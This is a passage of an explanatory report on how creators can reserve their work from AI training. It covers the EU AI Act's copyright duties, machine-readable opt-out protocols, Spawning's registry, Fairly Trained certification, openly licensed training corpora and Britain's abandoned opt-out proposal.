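Under copyright law, the illustrator must find out that a developer ignored her reservation, prove it and sue. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, shifts some of this work to developers. Article 53(1)(c) requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. In particular, the policy must provide for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology.

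According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser rules. But a preamble is not binding by itself, and a country's copyright law normally applies only within its borders. When the Munich judges ruled on what Suno had done in the United States, they applied American law.

Most large developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, as well as other machine-readable signals that either have been adopted by a standards body or are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. They may not bypass paywalls to collect data, and they must give rightsholders somewhere to send complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and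 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have the legal duty but must show in some other way that they meet it.

The promise about robots.txt applies to crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run for it. It does not clearly cover text that a company takes from an existing archive such as Common Crawl. The Code is weaker still on the problem Schrepel describes, since it only encourages companies with search engines to make sure that sites that refuse training don't rank lower in search results as a result.

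The duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, though this extension matters less each month as newer models replace them. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the results. The law also cannot be credited for the compliance of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, which obeyed complete bans in tests published before the Commission could penalise the companies. If a provider breached the duty, the illustrator would receive no compensation, because fines go to public funds.

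### The search for an accepted signal

A developer that must respect "machine-readable" reservations needs to know which ones to look for. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of generally accepted protocols that model providers would have to follow. A year later the list is still unfinished. Existing signals include Cloudflare's Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing.

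The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, came out of a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium and targets Article 4 directly. A publisher can put one file on its website, send the reservation along with each page, or add a line to the page's code:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

A value of 1 means that the rightsholder reserves TDM rights, and a further line can point to licence terms. The rightsholder doesn't have to know the name of any crawler, which fixes one of the worst faults of robots.txt. But the reservation covers every kind of mining, so someone who objects only to image generators also has to refuse many other uses.

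The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has a format that puts the refusal inside the image, video or audio file. It adds to Content Credentials, a system of signed records about where a file came from. The creator can mark data mining, AI training and generative AI training separately as allowed, not allowed or subject to conditions. This would suit the illustrator much better than anything on her blog host's server, because she can apply it herself and the refusal should stay with the fox if an admirer reposts it on a forum. However, many platforms strip metadata from uploaded pictures, and a crawler that checks only robots.txt will never see the refusal.

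With a short official list, creators would know which opt-out methods to use and developers would know which ones to check for. But developers may also treat any refusal outside the list as invalid, even one their software could easily read. While the Commission can decide what it will accept under the AI Act, only the courts can decide what counts as a reservation under Article 4. The Danish judges accepted one that such a list is unlikely to include.

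Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis, thinks the deeper problem is vocabulary, because protocols can work together only if "training" or "search" means the same thing in each of them. Keller co-edits the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft vocabulary, so he has a stake in this view, but the Hamburg case supports it. The agency's terms failed partly because a ban on bots isn't obviously a ban on data mining. Keller also fears that, without open standards, opt-outs will lead to a new layer of middlemen who charge for access to the web.

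### Pressure to change the rules

Rightsholders' groups mostly want developers to ask first or to pay. Meanwhile, GEMA, which earns its money from licences, changed its contracts in 2022 so that it could reserve text and data mining (TDM) rights on its members' behalf. Since 2023, its terms for online music have also required licensees to declare a reservation. A songwriter may therefore have opted out without ever having heard of Article 4. Such songwriters are better protected than most illustrators, although the decision is more GEMA's than their own.

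Technology companies want to keep the exception because it saves them the cost of licences, and they prefer a few standard signals to an open-ended duty to interpret opt-outs written in prose. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, also told the Commission not to narrow the exceptions for generative AI. It argues that text and data mining finds patterns and creates new knowledge instead of copying works for people to enjoy. That describes the fox post reasonably well, but not the nine songs in the Munich case. Euroconsumers also cites the quick adoption of the rules into national law as proof of their worth, although most member states missed the 2021 deadline.

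Creative Commons, whose free licences depend on people's willingness to share, generally favours letting machines analyse published works. It worries that if creators can only accept or refuse AI training, they will refuse, and less will be free to use. In 2025 it proposed "CC signals", which would let creators allow training in return for credit or a contribution to the commons. The proposal does not create new legal rights, so the signals would depend largely on goodwill.

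The European Parliament has moved towards the rightsholders' position. A study it commissioned recommended that lawmakers clarify or revise Article 4 to avoid unintended licensing loopholes, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. In a March 2026 resolution, the Parliament called for fair payment for creators and more transparency about training data. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can propose a change to the directive. The Commission took evidence in the summer and opened a consultation on the copyright rules in the autumn. It may have to draft any proposal before the Court of Justice has interpreted the current rules.

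## Have I Been Trained, Fairly Trained and the case for asking first

The illustrator can reserve her rights under EU law without ever learning whether anyone has copied her drawings. Since 2022 she has been able to search for them on a website called Have I Been Trained. Spawning, the start-up that built it, also keeps a list of creators' refusals that developers can check. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, instead certifies companies that had permission before they trained their models.

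### A search engine and a list of refusals

Have I Been Trained searches the image addresses and captions in LAION-5B. The illustrator can type keywords or upload a fox drawing to find similar pictures (The Decoder, *A new website makes AI training images searchable*). She can then add her drawings from the results to Spawning's Do Not Train registry.

A match shows that LAION-5B lists the drawing, but not whether a particular model learned from it. Registering the drawing doesn't remove it from the dataset. Before downloading the listed pictures, a developer can check their addresses against the registry through an API (which lets one program query another) and leave out the refused ones, but it faces no consequences if it doesn't.

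Spawning also designed ai.txt, a file in which website owners state whether AI developers may use their media. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that crawlers save links to pictures. A robots.txt ban added today is therefore too late for an address that LAION-5B already lists. A developer that honours ai.txt reads the file when it downloads the picture, so the illustrator can still refuse or change her mind. The file doesn't protect her 600 words about foxes, because the crawler has already copied them. Spawning argues that Article 4 makes ai.txt legally enforceable, but according to *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, it is unclear how its enforcement differs from that of robots.txt.

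By March 2023 the registry covered about 80 million images, or 1.4% of LAION-5B. Individual artists had entered only about 40,000 of them through the website. The rest came from platforms such as ArtStation, where artists post portfolios, and large rightsholders such as the stock library Shutterstock, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). Nobody has reported how many of the people who made those images had asked for them to be registered.

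Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed in December 2022 to leave registered images out of one future model, Stable Diffusion 3. Artists had until 3 March 2023 to register, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Earlier versions remained available. Stability AI released the new model in 2024 without publishing its training data, so artists cannot check whether the company kept its promise. TechCrunch's *Spawning wants to build more ethical AI training datasets* (2024) also names Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as a partner. Other developers are not required to use the registry.

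Another weakness is that the illustrator has to find and register copies of her work. If a newspaper reprints the fox drawing online, LAION-5B may list the newspaper's address too, and she has to register both. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, conceded the difficulty in VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*, asking "what if your image is on a news site?" A further limitation is that LAION-5B contains nothing the illustrator has published since the dataset's release in 2022.

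The latest development listed in a catalogue entry on the *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* is Face Reveal, a feature from September 2025. It is unclear whether the registry and ai.txt still work as intended in late 2026, or whether any major developer consults them.

### Opt-outs run by AI companies

In May 2024 OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which was supposed to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video and let owners decide whether OpenAI could train on them. The company aimed to have it ready by 2025, missed that date and appears never to have released it.

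Film studios got a faster response. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, users could make clips of famous characters unless the owners had opted out. The owners protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them finer control, closer to an opt-in. This change affected which characters Sora could show but did not undo any training.

### How many artists know they can refuse

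Opt-out tools work only for creators who have heard of them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* includes a survey of 203 artists, of whom 59% had never heard of robots.txt, although more than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers. Of the 38 who knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. The researchers recruited participants through artists' networks, and 83% had already taken some action against AI, most of them by using Glaze, a program that subtly alters pictures to make their style harder to imitate. Artists in general probably know even less about robots.txt.

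The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, more than three-quarters of which used one of eight hosting services. Squarespace offered a switch to block AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on. Carbonmade blocked two AI crawlers for everyone, so all of its artists were opted out, whether they knew it or not. As with the Czech online shops, the host's default mattered more than the owner's decision.

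### Newton-Rex's argument against opt-outs

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, led the development of Stability AI's music generator and resigned in 2023 over the company's view that training on unlicensed work was fair use. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), he argues that no improvement in the tools would make opt-outs fair.

His first premise is that creators control few of the places where their work appears. A song may play in someone else's video, and readers may share screenshots of an article. Neither robots.txt nor metadata reliably covers such copies. Software that recognises them could help, but it would miss a new recording of a registered song or a screenshot of a registered text.

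He also argues that most people who don't opt out don't know they can. In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI developers must ask permission. Yet when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. Many teachers on Udemy, an online course platform, heard about its opt-out only after the deadline. The artist survey supports Newton-Rex's claim, but lack of awareness probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the poll and the opt-out rate. Poll respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a principle, while AudioSparx's members may have expected some money from the deal.

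Even creators who opt out usually do so after companies have trained on their work. According to Newton-Rex, no opt-out scheme has made a company retrain its existing models from scratch. Companies also train new models on the output of older ones, so a work can keep influencing models after its owner has opted out.

Finally, opting out takes effort, which is hardest for the smallest creators. Newton-Rex has published music and writing on services from MySpace to Spotify, and would have to opt out with each of them, then do it again for every new piece. In mid-2024, 8.8% of the thousand most-visited sites on Cloudflare's network blocked AI crawlers, compared with 3% of the top million. He concludes that any opt-out will allow training on many works whose owners object, and that only an opt-in gives owners control.

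His strongest point is about effort, because better signals would reduce the burden but still leave it with the creator. An opt-in rule doesn't eliminate the problem of copies, since a stranger can repost the fox drawing and label it free to use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this "license laundering" in *The Common Pile v0.1* and rejected several sources of text because of it. Still, an opt-in rule keeps out a copy whose owner nobody can identify, which an opt-out rule would let in.

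### What Fairly Trained certifies

Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained in January 2024 to identify generative AI companies that ask permission before training on creators' work. Its *Licensed Model Certification* accepts training data that the developer owns, that is in the public domain worldwide, that has a suitable open licence, or that someone with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract. Any outside model the developer uses and any model that generated its synthetic data must meet the same standard. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used for each model.

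Applicants send a written submission, and Fairly Trained may ask for more information before deciding. It re-evaluates each certificate every year. A company with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, while one with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. The published procedure doesn't mention inspecting the data or testing the model, so the certificate depends heavily on the applicant's honesty. Fairly Trained collects the annual fee only if it approves the application, which gives it a mild incentive to approve.

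Nine companies had certificates at the launch, and most of them made music tools. In March 2024 KL3M became the first certified language model. Certificates must be renewed every year, so these early names are a poor guide to who holds one now. Companies that trained their chatbots on unlicensed web pages cannot qualify.

Fairly Trained can certify a developer without every creator's agreement, because it treats a licence from a record label or a stock image library as consent. If the magazine owns the fox drawings and licenses its archive for training, the developer can pass even if the illustrator objects and receives nothing. The requirements also don't set a minimum payment for creators.

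### Whether developers can do without unlicensed work

Opponents of an opt-in rule say that developers need far more text than they could license. Andrew Gass, a lawyer who has represented AI companies, gave the example of the *New York Times*, whose hundred-year archive contains 5.5 billion words, according to the news site PYMNTS. Apertus, a Swiss language model released in 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the equivalent of about 2,000 such archives. Gass also said that developers cannot reliably find and remove every copy of an opted-out work. Newton-Rex agreed, but thinks that creators shouldn't carry the burden in any case.

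Licensing could also favour rich developers without helping small creators much. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a British umbrella group, said that few deals had benefited individuals and any payments would be very small, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Publishers were doing better, with 39% of Independent Publishers' Guild members already licensing work to AI companies or in active talks.

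Some developers avoid these negotiations by training only on works that anyone is free to use. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court opinions, old books and computer code. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

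On more than half of the benchmarks, the 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. It did well on academic knowledge and especially on programming, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile has little of. Models seem to learn something from millions of posts like the illustrator's that they don't learn from court opinions.

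The comparison somewhat favors Comma, because its rivals came out in 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Comma's developers couldn't match that amount of text. Even for their 2-trillion-token model, they repeated some sources up to 16 times.

The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, and its compilers consider it infeasible to obtain consent for text collected from the whole web. *Apertus* (2025) instead uses ordinary web pages. Its developers removed pages that robots.txt closed to AI crawlers in January 2025, even from older crawls, and still had enough text for 15 trillion tokens. Developers can therefore honour opt-outs and still train on a large scale, but no one seems to have trained on that scale with openly licensed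 text alone.

An open licence also doesn't necessarily show that a creator consented to AI training. Many people chose one for their Wikipedia edits or programming advice years before chatbots existed, and Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners may not have had AI training in mind. Many of these licences require credit, which developers cannot yet reliably give for what a model has learned. Comma might not qualify for Fairly Trained's certificate, because its developers transcribed more than a million openly licensed YouTube videos with Whisper, an OpenAI model trained on audio collected across the web.

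### Britain's proposed opt-out

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception for AI training that rights holders could opt out of, much like Article 4. This would have replaced an opt-in rule, since British law has no exception for commercial data mining and a company generally needs permission to train a model in the UK.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. The UK government reported in March 2026 that 81% wanted to require licences in all cases, 10% wanted no change and 3% supported its plan. An earlier count, in the government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered only online responses and gave 88%, 7% and 3%. Most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries, and more than 3,000 used templates that campaigners had circulated, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

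Several AI developers also opposed the plan. They feared that opting out would be so easy that the exception would be useless, while creators' groups feared it would be so difficult that most works would remain available for training. The government said it could not forecast how many works people would opt out.

In March 2026 the UK government dropped the opt-out as its preferred approach. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The government promised to review how creators can control their work online. In August, replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs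 the parliamentary committee on culture, was still asking in October which minister was responsible and when the review would appear.

British creators have therefore kept their opt-in rule, but it gives them little protection because developers train most large models elsewhere. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over a model trained abroad. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because there was no evidence that it contained any of Getty's pictures. An appeal was pending in March 2026. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group, told the government that companies would train on British works whether or not their owners had opted out, and that the UK would only miss out on the economic benefit.

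Australia is considering an opt-out for commercial AI training. In October, all 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter urging the Australian government not to introduce one, according to the alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).
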